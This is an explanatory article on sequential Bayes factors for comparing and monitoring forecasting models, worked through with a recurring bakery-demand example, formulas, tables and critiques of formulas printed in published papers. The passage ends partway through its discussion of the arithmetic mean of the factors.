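# Sequential Bayes factors for comparing and monitoring forecasting models

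## What is compared when two forecasting models are judged one step at a time?

A sequential Bayes factor is a running comparison between two statistical models that forecast the same series of observations. Before each observation, each model produces a probability distribution for its value. Once the value is known, the analyst divides the probability density that one model assigned to it by the density that the other assigned. This ratio is the Bayes factor for that step. Statisticians use these factors to choose between models and to monitor a model in use, in settings such as financial trading or hospital care where people can't wait for the complete record.

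### Forecasts as probability densities

Suppose two people forecast tomorrow's demand at a bakery. Both give 200 loaves as their best guess, but one expects demand to fall within about 10 loaves of that figure and the other within about 20. Each forecast can be written exactly as a probability density, a curve over the possible values with a total area of 1. The area under the curve over any range is the probability that demand falls in that range. If both people use the bell-shaped normal curve, written N(m, v) with mean m and variance v (the square of the standard deviation), the narrow forecast is N(200, 100) and the wide forecast is N(200, 400).

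Suppose 230 customers each want a loaf. Both forecasters missed by 30, so any score based only on the distance between best guess and outcome will rate them equally, as it will whenever their best guesses agree. But their densities at 230 differ. The narrow curve has a height of 0.00044 and the wide curve a height of 0.0065, about fifteen times as much. Roughly speaking, the narrow forecaster had put the chance of selling exactly 230 loaves at 1 in 2,300, and the wide forecaster had put it at 1 in 150. If demand had been exactly 200, the narrow forecast would have done better, with a height of 0.040 against 0.020. Because the area under each curve is fixed at 1, a curve that covers more outcomes must be lower in the middle.

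The difference matters to the baker, who needs to know both how many loaves to expect to sell and how many spares to bake.

### Forecast, observe, update

Most models contain unknown quantities, such as the bakery's underlying level of demand. A Bayesian analysis describes the analyst's uncertainty about these with a density too, called the prior before a new observation and the posterior after it. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying the prior at each possible level by the density of the observed value given that level, then rescaling the result so that its area is 1.

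The forecast comes from averaging over the unknown level. Write θ for the level, y_t for the observation at time t, and D_{t-1} for all the observations up to time t−1. The one-step predictive density is

p(y_t | D_{t-1}) = ∫ p(y_t | θ) p(θ | D_{t-1}) dθ.

Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli (2007), in *Dynamic Linear Models with R*, work this out for a shipwrecked sailor on a small island who takes noisy measurements of the distance to the coast. If the noise has variance σ² and the sailor's current posterior for the distance is N(m, C), the predictive density for the next measurement is N(m, C + σ²). The forecast variance therefore has two parts, one for the sailor's ignorance of the true distance and one for the error of the instrument. When a measurement y arrives, the mean moves from m to

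m + [C / (C + σ²)] (y − m),

and the variance falls from C to σ²C / (σ² + C). This posterior then serves as the prior for the next measurement, so the sailor can throw the old readings away.

A shortcut is to treat the estimate m as the truth and forecast N(m, σ²). Philip Dawid calls this a plug-in forecast in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. It is a legitimate forecast and can be scored, but it is too narrow because it omits C, especially early in a record, when C is large.

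Dawid describes a repeating cycle in which the forecaster issues a forecast for the next value, observes that value and moves on by one. His "no peeping" rule requires the forecaster to commit to each forecast before seeing the outcome. Much of the appeal of one-step comparison comes from this rule, because a model with many adjustable parts can always closely match the data used to fit it but has no such advantage on a value that has yet to arrive. Dawid's conference tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, likens the procedure to cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from the fitting.

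### A drifting level and the discount factor

Petris and colleagues contrast an island, whose distance from the coast is fixed, with a lifeboat, whose distance changes from one measurement to the next. Most series that people want to forecast behave more like the lifeboat. Jordan Oakley's *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models* (2019) examines one such series, the hourly urine output of patients who had just had heart surgery, which doctors watch for signs of kidney failure. A regression line with fixed coefficients could not follow the changing trend, and its prediction intervals were too wide to help clinicians.

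A dynamic linear model lets the hidden coefficients drift and re-estimates them after every observation. Its simplest form, as *Bayesian forecasting and scalable multivariate volatility analysis using simultaneous graphical dynamic models* (2016) notes, is the local-level model, which has a single hidden coefficient:

y_t = θ_t + noise with variance V

θ_t = θ_{t-1} + drift with variance W_t

The drift variance W_t is hard to choose directly, so analysts usually set it through a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that ties the drift to the current uncertainty about the level. If C_{t-1} is the posterior variance after the last observation, then W_t = C_{t-1}(1 − δ)/δ. *Sequential Bayesian Model Selection of Regular Vine Copulas* (2015) applies this rule to nine series of daily financial returns. Adding the drift to C_{t-1} gives C_{t-1}/δ, so the analyst simply divides yesterday's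 variance by δ before forecasting today. With δ = 1 the level is static, and a lower δ allows larger changes, as *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models* (2019) explains.

One pass through the cycle then runs as follows. Let m_{t-1} be the current estimate of the level.

1. Widen the uncertainty: R_t = C_{t-1}/δ.
2. Forecast: the predictive density is N(m_{t-1}, Q_t), with Q_t = R_t + V.
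3. Observe y_t and compute the error e_t = y_t − m_{t-1}.
4. Update: m_t = m_{t-1} + K_t e_t and C_t = K_t V, where K_t = R_t/Q_t.

If V is constant, the variances settle down after enough observations. Setting C_t equal to C_{t-1} in these equations gives C = (1 − δ)V, K = 1 − δ and Q = V/δ. So the discount factor alone fixes how much of each error feeds into the estimated level, and also how wide the forecast is relative to the noise. For a bakery with V = 63, two common choices of δ lead to these values:

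| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the level after today's update (C) | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| Variance of the level before tomorrow's observation (R) | 7 | 27 |
| Variance of tomorrow's forecast (Q) | 70 | 90 |
| Share of the forecast error added to the level (K) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

After a day on which demand exceeds the forecast by 20 loaves, the model with δ = 0.9 raises its estimate of the level by 2 loaves and the model with δ = 0.7 raises it by 6. The slower model will forecast better the next day if the surge was a fluke, and the faster one will if the bakery has gained new regular customers.

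The two models in a comparison are often the same model with different discount factors. For example, *Dynamic modeling of mean-reverting spreads for statistical arbitrage* (Triantafyllopoulos and Montana, 2009) compares models that forecast the gap between the prices of two related assets. These models share one structure and can differ only in their discount factors and in the coefficients that govern how the hidden quantities evolve.

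Point errors and forecast densities can favour different discount factors. The case study in *Bayesian forecasting and scalable multivariate volatility analysis using simultaneous graphical dynamic models* covers 401 series from 2003 to 2013. The total log density of the one-step forecasts rose with one of the discount factors, but the mean absolute error of the point forecasts was lowest at 0.997 and higher on either side. An analyst who looked only at point errors would have chosen 0.997 and given up some accuracy in the forecast distributions.

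### The one-step Bayes factor

Call the two models M1 and M2. The one-step Bayes factor at time t is

H_t = p(y_t | D_{t-1}, M1) / p(y_t | D_{t-1}, M2),

the density that M1 gave to the observation divided by the density that M2 gave to it. In the bakery, let M1 be the source of the narrow forecast and M2 the source of the wide one. Then H_t is 2 on the day when demand is exactly 200 and about 0.07 on the day when it is 230. Counting errors in tens of loaves turns the two forecasts into N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) and leaves H_t as it was, since the change of unit rescales both densities alike.

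The calculation uses only the two heights at y_t. It doesn't depend on how the models produced their forecasts or on what they would have forecast had the past been different. The weak prequential principle, which Dawid and Vovk set out in *Prequential probability*, requires that a measure of a forecaster's success depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. The ratio H_t meets this requirement. An ordinary significance level generally does not, because it is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and calculating it requires the model's probabilities for sequences that never happened.

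Comparing models at each step can also reveal differences that an average hides. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) compares two models that are identical except for their discount factors, 0.9 for M1 and 0.7 for M2. The mean of H_t over the series was 0.996, which suggests that the models performed about equally, but plotting H_t over time showed a slight advantage for M1 in the first 50 steps and again between steps 100 and 200. Because the advantage was slight, the example supports plotting H_t more strongly than it supports choosing a discount factor of 0.9.

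What H_t does to an analyst's opinion of the two models follows from Bayes' rule. The odds on M1 against M2 are the probability of M1 divided by the probability of M2. In the form that Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give,

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

On the day when demand was 230, H_t was about 0.07. An analyst who began with even odds now has odds of 0.07 to 1 in favour of M1, a probability of about 6 per cent. A colleague who began at 10 to 1 in favour of M1 now has odds of about 0.7 to 1, or 41 per cent. They still disagree about the models, but both multiplied their odds by the same number, so Kass and Raftery treat the factor as the evidence from the data, separate from anyone's starting opinion. The next day, the posterior odds become the prior odds and are multiplied by a new factor, so the factor for the whole record is the product of the daily factors.

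To turn the odds into probabilities, the analyst has to assume that one of the two models is right, so that their probabilities add up to 1. Computing H_t does not require this assumption, so someone who believes neither model can still read it as a comparison of two forecasts.

### Origins of the method

Harold Jeffreys developed what is now called the Bayes factor in papers of 1935 and 1936 and in his book *Theory of Probability* (1939). He called his methods significance tests, a label Kass and Raftery consider misleading because he was mainly concerned with comparing the predictions of two competing scientific theories. The underlying idea is to give a general law some prior probability of being exactly true. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces this idea to three papers that Jeffreys wrote with Dorothy Wrinch between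 1919 and 1923, and argues that a 1932 paper by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane may have prompted Jeffreys to turn it into a working test. Alan Turing independently developed a simpler version and used it in the wartime attack on the Enigma cipher. He called it the "factor", and his assistant I. J. Good gave it its full name.

The emphasis on successive forecasts came from Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. Dawid proposed converting any method of inference into a forecasting system and judging it by how its one-step forecasts turn out. He called this approach "prequential", a word he coined from "predictive" and "sequential". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he credits meteorologists, whose ways of scoring probability forecasts struck him as more sensible than what statisticians were doing. He recalls that hardly anyone took up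 the proposal, and Shafer remembers colleagues asking how it could be fundamental when most of statistics deals with observations in batches.

In the same interview, Dawid acknowledges that the theory is limited to forecasts one step ahead. When a forecaster predicts a week ahead every day, the results start to depend on assumptions about the process behind the data, and Dawid says he does not know how to handle that problem. Evidence that one model forecasts tomorrow's demand better than another does not establish that it will also forecast next month's demand better.

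Mike West's "Bayesian Model Monitoring" (1986) introduced the ratio to routine forecast monitoring. West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, extended the technique to a wide class of dynamic models and added a way to reject outliers and adapt to abrupt changes automatically. Triantafyllopoulos and Montana refer readers to Chapter 11 of West and Harrison's textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (1997) for the foundations. This kind of monitoring doesn't need a second real model, since the analyst can construct an alternative from the model in use. Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix-variate Models*, build on West's 1986 paper to look for outliers in data where each observation is a table of numbers, such as the trade flows between countries.

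## How is the one-step Bayes factor calculated, and what does a value above or below 1 mean?

### Two normal forecasts

When both forecasts are normal curves, the calculation needs only the variance and the error of each forecast. Suppose M1 forecasts N(f_1, Q_1), M2 forecasts N(f_2, Q_2), and the value y then occurs. The errors are e_1 = y − f_1 and e_2 = y − f_2. At a distance e from its centre, a normal curve with variance Q has the height

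p = (2πQ)^(−1/2) exp(−e²/(2Q)).

Dividing M1's height by M2's and taking natural logarithms gives

log H_t = ½ log(Q_2/Q_1) − ½ (e_1²/Q_1 − e_2²/Q_2).

The term ½ log(Q_2/Q_1) favors the narrower forecast. It is positive if M1 has the smaller variance, and the analyst knows its value before the observation arrives. The rest of the formula penalizes error. It divides each squared error by the forecast variance, so a miss of 30 loaves brings a larger penalty for a narrow forecast than for a wide one. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the density it gave to the outcome, so log H_t is M1's log score minus M2's.

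In the bakery example, M1 forecasts N(0, 1) and M2 forecasts N(0, 4), in units of ten loaves. Both have mean 0, so both models make the same error e, and the formula reduces to log H_t = log 2 − 0.375e², or H_t = 2 exp(−0.375e²).

| Error e | Density under M1 | Density under M2 | Reward for narrowness | Penalty for error | H_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.693 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 0.693 | 0.375 | 1.37 |
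| 2 | 0.054 | 0.121 | 0.693 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.065 | 0.693 | 3.375 | 0.07 |

M1 can gain at most a factor of 2 in one step, for a perfect hit, but there is no limit to what it can lose. An error of 5 gives H_t = 0.00017, and M1 would need 13 perfect forecasts in a row to make up for it. (Errors much larger than this can make a computer round both densities to zero, so it is safer to subtract the log densities than to divide the densities.)

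Models that differ only in their discount factors are usually much closer. Suppose M1 and M2 are the earlier bakery models with δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.7, whose forecast variances are 70 and 90, and both forecast 200 loaves. If demand is exactly 200, H_t is only √(90/70) = 1.13. If demand is 220, H_t is 0.60, because M1 has the narrower curve. After a demand of 220, the forecasts rise to 202 and 206, so H_t now depends on the centres of the two curves as well as their widths. It is 0.33 if demand is 220 again the next day and 1.35 if demand falls back to 200.

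### When the noise variance is unknown

The normal formula assumes that the analyst knows how noisy the observations are. Usually the analyst has to estimate the noise from the same data, and uncertainty about that estimate makes large errors more likely than a normal curve implies.

Write σ² for the unknown noise variance. For any given σ², the forecast is N(f, σ²Q), where Q now expresses the forecast variance as a multiple of the noise variance. The analyst's posterior for σ² is usually an inverse gamma density, which keeps its form from one update to the next. It depends on two numbers: S, the current estimate of σ², and n, the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information lies behind that estimate. In a model with a constant noise variance, n rises by 1 with each observation. The predictive density averages the normal forecast over this posterior:

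p(y) = ∫ N(y; f, σ²Q) p(σ²) dσ².

Apart from constants, the expression inside the integral is

(σ²)^(−(n+3)/2) exp{−(nS + e²/Q)/(2σ²)}.

This again has the inverse gamma form, so the integral has an exact value. If s = QS stands for the squared scale of the forecast, the result is

p(y) = c_n s^(−1/2) [1 + e²/(ns)]^(−(n+1)/2),

which is a Student t curve. The constant c_n depends only on n, so it cancels when both models have the same degrees of freedom. The one-step Bayes factor is then

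H_t = (s_2/s_1)^(1/2) × {[1 + e_2²/(n s_2)] / [1 + e_1²/(n s_1)]}^((n+1)/2),

where n is the degrees of freedom before the observation arrives. The square root is the reward for narrowness and the part in braces is the penalty for error, as before.

Setting s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 4 shows how the amount of information changes the recurring example:

| Error e | H_t with n = 3 | H_t with n = 30 | H_t with known variance |
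|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Triantafyllopoulos and Montana suggest n = 3 as a starting value, so the left-hand column describes a model at the beginning of its record. A large error is weaker evidence at that stage, because it may only mean that the noise is greater than the analyst thought. H_t also has a lower bound, (s_1/s_2)^(n/2), which it approaches as the error grows. This bound is 1/8 for n = 3 and about one in a billion for n = 30.

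The formula that Triantafyllopoulos and Montana print for this factor contains a slip. In the notation used here, it is

[(n s_2 + e_2²)/(n s_1 + e_1²)]^((n+1)/2) × (s_1/s_2)^((n+1)/2).

Rearranging the derived formula gives the printed formula, except that the exponent on s_1/s_2 is n/2. Setting both errors to zero shows which is right. H_t should then be the ratio of the heights of the two peaks, which is 2 in the example, but the printed formula gives 1 whatever the scales are. At every other error it also gives half the correct value, so M1 could never come out ahead. The printed log-likelihood for choosing discount factors also lacks the scale term, so for given errors it always rises as the forecast gets wider.

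The error may be only in the printed formula, but a program that copies it will favour wide forecasts. *Forecasting with time-varying vector autoregressive models* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2008) gives a version that includes the missing term. It forecasts several series at once, so the scales are matrices, and the term that favours narrower forecasts is the square root of the ratio of their determinants.

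### Both densities must describe the same quantity

A density is a probability per unit of the variable being forecast, so its value depends on the unit. H_t stays the same if the unit changes for both models, but it is meaningless if the models use different units.

Suppose one model forecasts demand as N(200, 100) and another forecasts the logarithm of demand, with a mean of log 200 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Near 200 loaves, a change of 0.05 in the logarithm is a change of about 10 loaves, so the two forecasts are almost identical. If demand is 200, however, the first density is 0.040 per loaf and the second is 7.98 per unit of log demand. Dividing one by the other would make the second model look 200 times better. The second density should first be converted to a density per loaf by dividing it by the observed demand, which gives 0.040 again.

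A count model gives a probability for demand of exactly 230 loaves, while a normal model gives a density at 230. To compare them, the analyst can replace the density with the area under the normal curve between 229.5 and 230.5. If both models forecast counts, H_t is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observed count y. For two Poisson forecasts, a common choice for counts, with means λ_1 and λ_2, this ratio is (λ_1/λ_2)^y exp(λ_2 − λ_1).

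It is easy to break the rule by accident when working with standardised errors. Analysts often divide each forecast error by the scale of its forecast, giving u = e/√Q, to check whether a model's errors are about as large as it predicted. For that purpose the standardised error works well. But the density of u is √Q times the density of y, and Q differs between the models. If each model standardises the error by its own scale, the ratio of the densities is

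√(Q_1/Q_2) × H_t,

and the reward for narrowness has gone. In the recurring example this leaves exp(−0.375e²), which is 1 for a perfect forecast and below 1 for every other outcome. The wide forecast would win every time, or at worst tie. A forecaster could beat any rival with the same best guess just by claiming to know less.

*Multivariate Stochastic Volatility with Bayesian Dynamic Linear Models* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2018) defines the log factor this way. *Fast estimation of multivariate stochastic volatility* (Triantafyllopoulos and Montana, 2018) uses the same definition to compare a discount factor of 0.7 (M1) with one of 0.95 (M2) on the daily movements of eight currencies against the US dollar from 1980 to 1997. The log factor was positive on only 37 of 4,774 days, and its mean was −6.27.

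Most of that figure doesn't depend on the exchange rates. The models have different degrees of freedom, so the constants in their Student t densities don't cancel, and they contribute −6.06 to the log factor every day. These constants belong in the calculation, but so does the missing scale term, which would offset much of their effect. If volatility were steady, this term would add roughly 4 to each day's log factor. The Bayes factors would still favour M2, but by much less. The paper's check on the size of the standardised errors also favours M2. Their mean square should be close to 1, and it was 0.91 for M2 and 0.07 for M1. The choice of 0.95 may well have been right, but the reported Bayes factors greatly exaggerate the evidence for it.

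Kass and Raftery warn that calculating a Bayes factor requires keeping every constant in the likelihood. People used to other likelihood methods can easily forget this, since many of those methods let them drop constants.

### When there is no formula for the density

The average over the unknown quantities has no exact solution for many models, such as those with heavy-tailed noise or a hidden level that changes non-linearly. For these models, the analyst can estimate the predictive density by simulation.

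Carvalho, Johannes and colleagues (2010), in *Particle Learning and Smoothing*, describe a method that does this as the data arrive. It represents the current posterior by a large number of "particles", each of which is one possible combination of the hidden state and the model's fixed parameters. When a new observation arrives, the computer

1. calculates the density of the observation under each particle and averages these densities to estimate p(y_t | D_{t-1});
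2. draws a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to those densities;
3. moves each particle's hidden state forward, taking the new observation into account;
4. updates each particle's summary of the data and uses it to draw new values for the fixed parameters.

Running this for both models and dividing one average by the other gives an estimate of H_t. The main alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which simulates from the posterior for a fixed set of data. Carvalho and colleagues point out that an analyst using it for sequential forecasts would have to repeat the whole simulation after every observation.

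Simulation introduces error, which is largest for surprising observations, and these also move H_t the most. Suppose that M1's forecast N(0, 1) combines a variance of 0.5 for the hidden level with a variance of 0.5 for the noise, and that the computer draws 1,000 independent values of the level (particles). For an observation at 0, the standard error of the estimated density is about 1 per cent of the true density. For an observation at 3, it is about 15 per cent, because only the few particles with unusually high levels contribute much to the average. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 220,000 particles.

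Errors can also build up over time, since each set of particles comes from the one before. Carvalho and colleagues say that users have to study this case by case. In one experiment they simulated 100 observations from a local-level model and compared two versions of their method. One version stored a sampled value of the hidden level in each particle, and the other stored the level's mean and variance and averaged over the level exactly. With 100,000 particles the results were much the same. With 5,000, the version with exact averaging had less error and less bias, especially in its estimates of the two variances. This supports doing as much of the averaging as possible by formula, though the evidence about Bayes factors is indirect because the experiment measured errors in the estimated level and variances. An analyst can also repeat the simulation with different random numbers and see how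 much H_t changes.

### Reading the factor against 1

An H_t above 1 means that M1 gave the observed value a higher density than M2 did, and an H_t below 1 means the reverse. In the recurring example, H_t = 2 exp(−0.375e²) equals 1 at |e| = 1.36, so any demand within about 14 loaves of the forecast favours M1.

A value of exactly 1 means only that the two forecast densities are equal at the observed value. Identical forecasts always give a factor of 1, but different forecasts can too. In the recurring example, both densities are 0.158 at an error of 1.36, yet the chance of an error larger than 3 is 0.3 per cent under M1 and 13 per cent under M2. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* is therefore wrong to state that a factor of 1 implies that the models provide the same forecast distributions. Triantafyllopoulos makes a similar mistake in taking a log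 factor of 0 to mean that the models produce similar forecasts.

Counting how often H_t favours each model can be misleading, because it favours M1 often but only slightly, and M2 less often but much more strongly. If M1 is true, meaning that the observations follow N(0, 1), H_t exceeds 1 in 83 per cent of steps. If M2 is true, H_t still exceeds 1 in 50 per cent of steps. An analyst who saw this even split might conclude that the models are equally good, although it is the result to expect when M2 is true.

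The problem gets worse as the models become more alike. When the forecasts have variances of 70 and 90, again with the same centre, the narrower one has the higher density on 71 per cent of days if it is right and on 65 per cent of days if the wider one is right. Telling these percentages apart would take a long record, and counting wins ignores the size of each win, which contains most of the information.

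The size of a single factor tells the analyst more. For the forecasts N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), the chances of a low value are:

| H_t is below | If M1 is true | If M2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 2.9% | 27% |
| 1/10 | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1/20 | 0.2% | 12% |

A value below 1/10 is quite strong evidence against M1, but a single step usually won't produce one even when M2 is true. The choice of alarm limit determines the tradeoff between false alarms and delays in detecting a failing model.

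### Why the factor averages 1 when M2 is true

If M2 is true, the expected value of H_t is exactly 1, however different the two forecasts are. Write p_1(y) and p_2(y) for the two predictive densities. To find the expected value, multiply H_t at each possible outcome by the density of that outcome under M2, and integrate:

E(H_t | D_{t-1}, M2) = ∫ [p_1(y)/p_2(y)] p_2(y) dy = ∫ p_1(y) dy = 1.

The p_2 terms cancel, leaving the integral of M1's density, which is 1 as long as M2 gives positive density to every outcome that M1 does. Otherwise, the integral misses part of M1's density and the expected value is less than 1.

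In the recurring example with M2 true, H_t averages 1.64 over the half of steps on which it is above 1 and 0.35 over the other half, so its overall average is 1. If M1 is true, the expected value of H_t is 1.51. An average near 1 is therefore not evidence that the two models are tied, since H_t averages 1 even when M2 is the right model.

The result also limits how often a single factor can strongly favour the wrong model. If M2 is true, the chance that H_t is 20 or more is at most 5 per cent, because otherwise those steps alone would bring the average above 1. By the same argument with the models swapped, if M1 is true, the chance that H_t is 1/20 or less is also at most 5 per cent. This limit holds for any pair of forecasts, so it is often far above the true figure, which is 0.2 per cent in the recurring example.

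Analysts can use the same fact to test their software. *A Good Check on the Bayes Factor* (Sekulovski) describes a procedure, named after I. J. Good, in which the analyst simulates many data sets from one model, computes the Bayes factor in favour of the other model for each, and checks that the average is close to 1. A second check is that the average Bayes factor in favour of a model, when that model is true, equals the average squared Bayes factor in its favour when the other model is true. Both averages are 1.51 in the recurring example.

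This check would expose both of the faulty formulas described above. When M2 is true, the ratio of separately standardised errors averages 0.5 rather than 1 for the recurring forecasts, and so does the misprinted Student t formula with s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 4. The check works best when the analyst simulates from the model with the wider forecast. If the analyst simulates from M1 and averages 1/H_t instead, the expected value is still 1, but the variance is infinite. Rare, enormous values then dominate the average, which may stay far from 1 even if the software is correct.

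Passing the check doesn't prove that the software works, because a program that returned 1 every time would pass both parts. Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025) find that the check misses many errors that two other methods can detect. The first method tests the computed model probabilities. Among simulated cases where a model receives a probability of 70 per cent, it should be the true source of the data in about 70 per cent. The second is an improved form of simulation-based calibration, which tests whether the known values used to simulate the data are consistent with the computed posteriors. Modrák and colleagues show that this second method can detect any error in the computation if the analyst chooses the right quantities to test, including some errors that the first method can't detect.

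### Scales of evidence

Several authors have given verbal labels to ranges of Bayes factors. Jeffreys set his boundaries at half-powers of 10, as StatLect's *Jeffreys' scale* explains. Kass and Raftery used fewer categories and required a larger Bayes factor before calling evidence strong. The table applies to H_t when H_t favours M1 and to 1/H_t when H_t favours M2.

| Label | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
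|---|---|---|
| Barely worth mentioning | 1 to 3.2 | 1 to 3 |
| "Substantial" (Jeffreys) or "positive" (Kass and Raftery) | 3.2 to 10 | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 10 to 32 | 20 to 150 |
| Very strong | 32 to 100 | Over 150 |
| Decisive | Over 100 | Not used |

If the starting odds are even, a Bayes factor of 3 gives the favoured model a probability of 75 per cent, a factor of 20 gives 95 per cent and a factor of 150 gives just over 99 per cent. Kass and Raftery consider probability itself the meaningful scale. They describe the labels as a rough statement about standards of evidence in scientific investigation, and say the right standard may depend on the context. Their example is a criminal trial, where one author has argued that forensic evidence alone should be conclusive only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

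Jeffreys designed his scale for comparing scientific theories, usually with a whole body of data, and it fits single forecasts badly. In the recurring example, H_t can never exceed 2, so no single observation could provide evidence for M1 that was worth mentioning, even if M1 were exactly right. Evidence against M1 can easily reach the higher grades. When M1 is correct, H_t still falls below 1/10 in about 0.5 per cent of steps, so a bakery that checked its forecasts every day would find "strong" evidence against a correct model once or twice a year.

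## How can the whole sequence be summed up?

A single low factor is often a fluke, so analysts combine the factors from many steps. Since each factor multiplies the odds in turn, the natural summary is their product,

B_T = H_1 × H_2 × … × H_T,

which is the cumulative Bayes factor.

### Why the product is the ordinary Bayes factor

The usual definition of a Bayes factor doesn't mention forecasts. It is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the density it gives to the whole record, averaged over its prior for the unknown parameters:

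p(D_T | M) = ∫ p(D_T | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

This ratio equals B_T. To see why, start with two observations. Their joint density is the density of the first times the density of the second given the first:

p(y_1, y_2 | M) = p(y_1 | M) × p(y_2 | y_1, M).

A third observation contributes the factor p(y_3 | y_1, y_2, M), and each later observation contributes a factor in the same way. Each factor is a one-step predictive density, so a model's marginal likelihood is the product of all its one-step densities. Dividing M1's product by M2's and pairing the factors for each step gives H_1 × H_2 × … × H_T.

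Suppose two models forecast whether the bakery will sell out each day. M1 always gives a probability of 1/2. M2 treats the chance of selling out as unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Its forecast under Bayes' rule is then (sell-outs so far + 1)/(days so far + 2).

| Day | Sold out? | Probability M1 gave to this | Probability M2 gave to this | H_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
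| 1 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | No | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/5 | 0.83 |

The product of the last column is 1.25. The ratio of the marginal likelihoods is also 1.25, since the probability of this record is 1/16 under M1 and ∫ q³(1 − q) dq = 1/20 under M2. If the day without a sell-out had come first, the factors would have been 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.83, and their product would still have been 1.25. The order makes no difference here because each model assigns the same probability to these results in any order, but it usually does matter under a model with a drifting level.

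The identity requires each forecast to be averaged over the model's unknowns. With plug-in forecasts, which use point estimates instead, the product still compares the two models' track records, but it is no longer a ratio of marginal likelihoods.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log B_T = log H_1 + log H_2 + … + log H_T.

The log Bayes factor for M1 over M2 is M1's total log score minus M2's. One reason to prefer the log score to other scores is that, up to a change of scale, it is the only one that is both "proper" and "local" (Geweke and Amisano, 2009, *Optimal Prediction Pools*). Under a proper score, forecasters can't expect to gain by reporting something other than what they believe. A local score depends only on the density the forecast gave to the value that occurred.

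### Reading the running total

A plot of log B_t against time shows the total evidence up to each date. The line rises when M1 forecasts better and falls when M2 does. The change in height between two dates is the log Bayes factor for that period alone, given all earlier data. A line that is high but falling therefore means that M1 has forecast better overall but is now forecasting worse than M2.

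The line is usually less steady in one direction than the other. In the recurring example, it can rise by at most 0.69 (the log of 2) in one step but can fall by any amount. If M1 is true, it climbs by 0.32 per step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If M2 is true, it falls by 0.81 per step on average, with a standard deviation of 2.12, so much of the fall comes in a few large drops. A steady decline and a single drop can end at the same height, and only the plot will tell them apart. (A single drop may be due to an outlier.)

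Lavine, Cron and West (2020), in *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models*, use such a plot to compare two models of traffic on the Fox News website. The data are counts of visitors moving to the News pages from 11 other categories in each five-minute interval of one day. M1 models each flow separately, and M2 links the flows through shared factors. The line falls through the day, so the evidence for M2 keeps growing. The printed formula for this total sums the density ratios without taking logs. However, the plotted values are negative, which a sum of density ratios can never be, so the calculation must have used logs.

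How to read a plot like this depends on which model is in the numerator. Lavine and colleagues put their new model in the denominator, so a falling line is evidence in its favor.

### Other summaries

The product B_T grows or shrinks with the length of the record, so it is awkward for comparing records of different lengths. Dividing log B_T by T gives the mean log factor, and its exponential is the geometric mean of the factors. Both describe the typical advantage per step but not the strength of the evidence. A mean log factor of 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of about 1.1 over 10 steps and about 22,000 over 1,000 steps.

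Analysts also use the arithmetic mean, the median and the share of steps on which H_t is above 1. The table gives the long-run value of each summary for the forecasts N(0, 1) and N(0, 4).

| Summary | If M1 is true | If M2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log factor | 0.32 | −0.81 |
| Geometric mean | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| Product of 20 steps at the mean log factor | 580 | 1 in 10 million |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.51 | 1.00 |
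| Median | 1.69 | 1.01 |
| Share of steps above 1 | 83% | 50% |

When M2 is true, only the first three rows point to it, while the other three suggest a tie no matter how long the record is. One strange observation can hardly change the median or the share above 1, but for the same reason they don't reflect the large margins by which M2 wins.

The cumulative Bayes factor takes some time to favour the better model reliably. If M2 is true, the factor favours M1 half the time after one step, 8 per cent of the time after ten steps and 2 per cent after twenty.

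### What the arithmetic mean measures

If H_t is 4 on one day and 1/4 on the next, the product is 1, so the models are tied, but the arithmetic mean is 2.125. Swapping the models turns the factors into 1/4 and 4, which have the same mean, so each model would appear to be beating the other.

The mean of the Bayes factors can mislead because a ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below zero, so M1's wins move the mean much more than its losses do. For example, nine factors of 0.1 and one of 20 have a mean of 2.09, which seems to favour M1, but their product is one 50-millionth, which favours the other model.

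The problem is just as bad in the long run. If M2 is true, the arithmetic mean settles at 1, the expected value of H_t, so it doesn't show that M2 is ahead. If the factors were inverted to put M2 in the numerator, their mean would have no finite limit. The result therefore depends heavily on which model the analyst happens to put in the numerator.

The arithmetic mean does answer a different question, which follows from Geweke and Amisano's work on mixing forecasts. Suppose an analyst gives weight w to M1's density and 1 − w to M2's. The total log score of the mixture, measured from M2's own score, is

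Σ log[1 + w(H_t − 1)].

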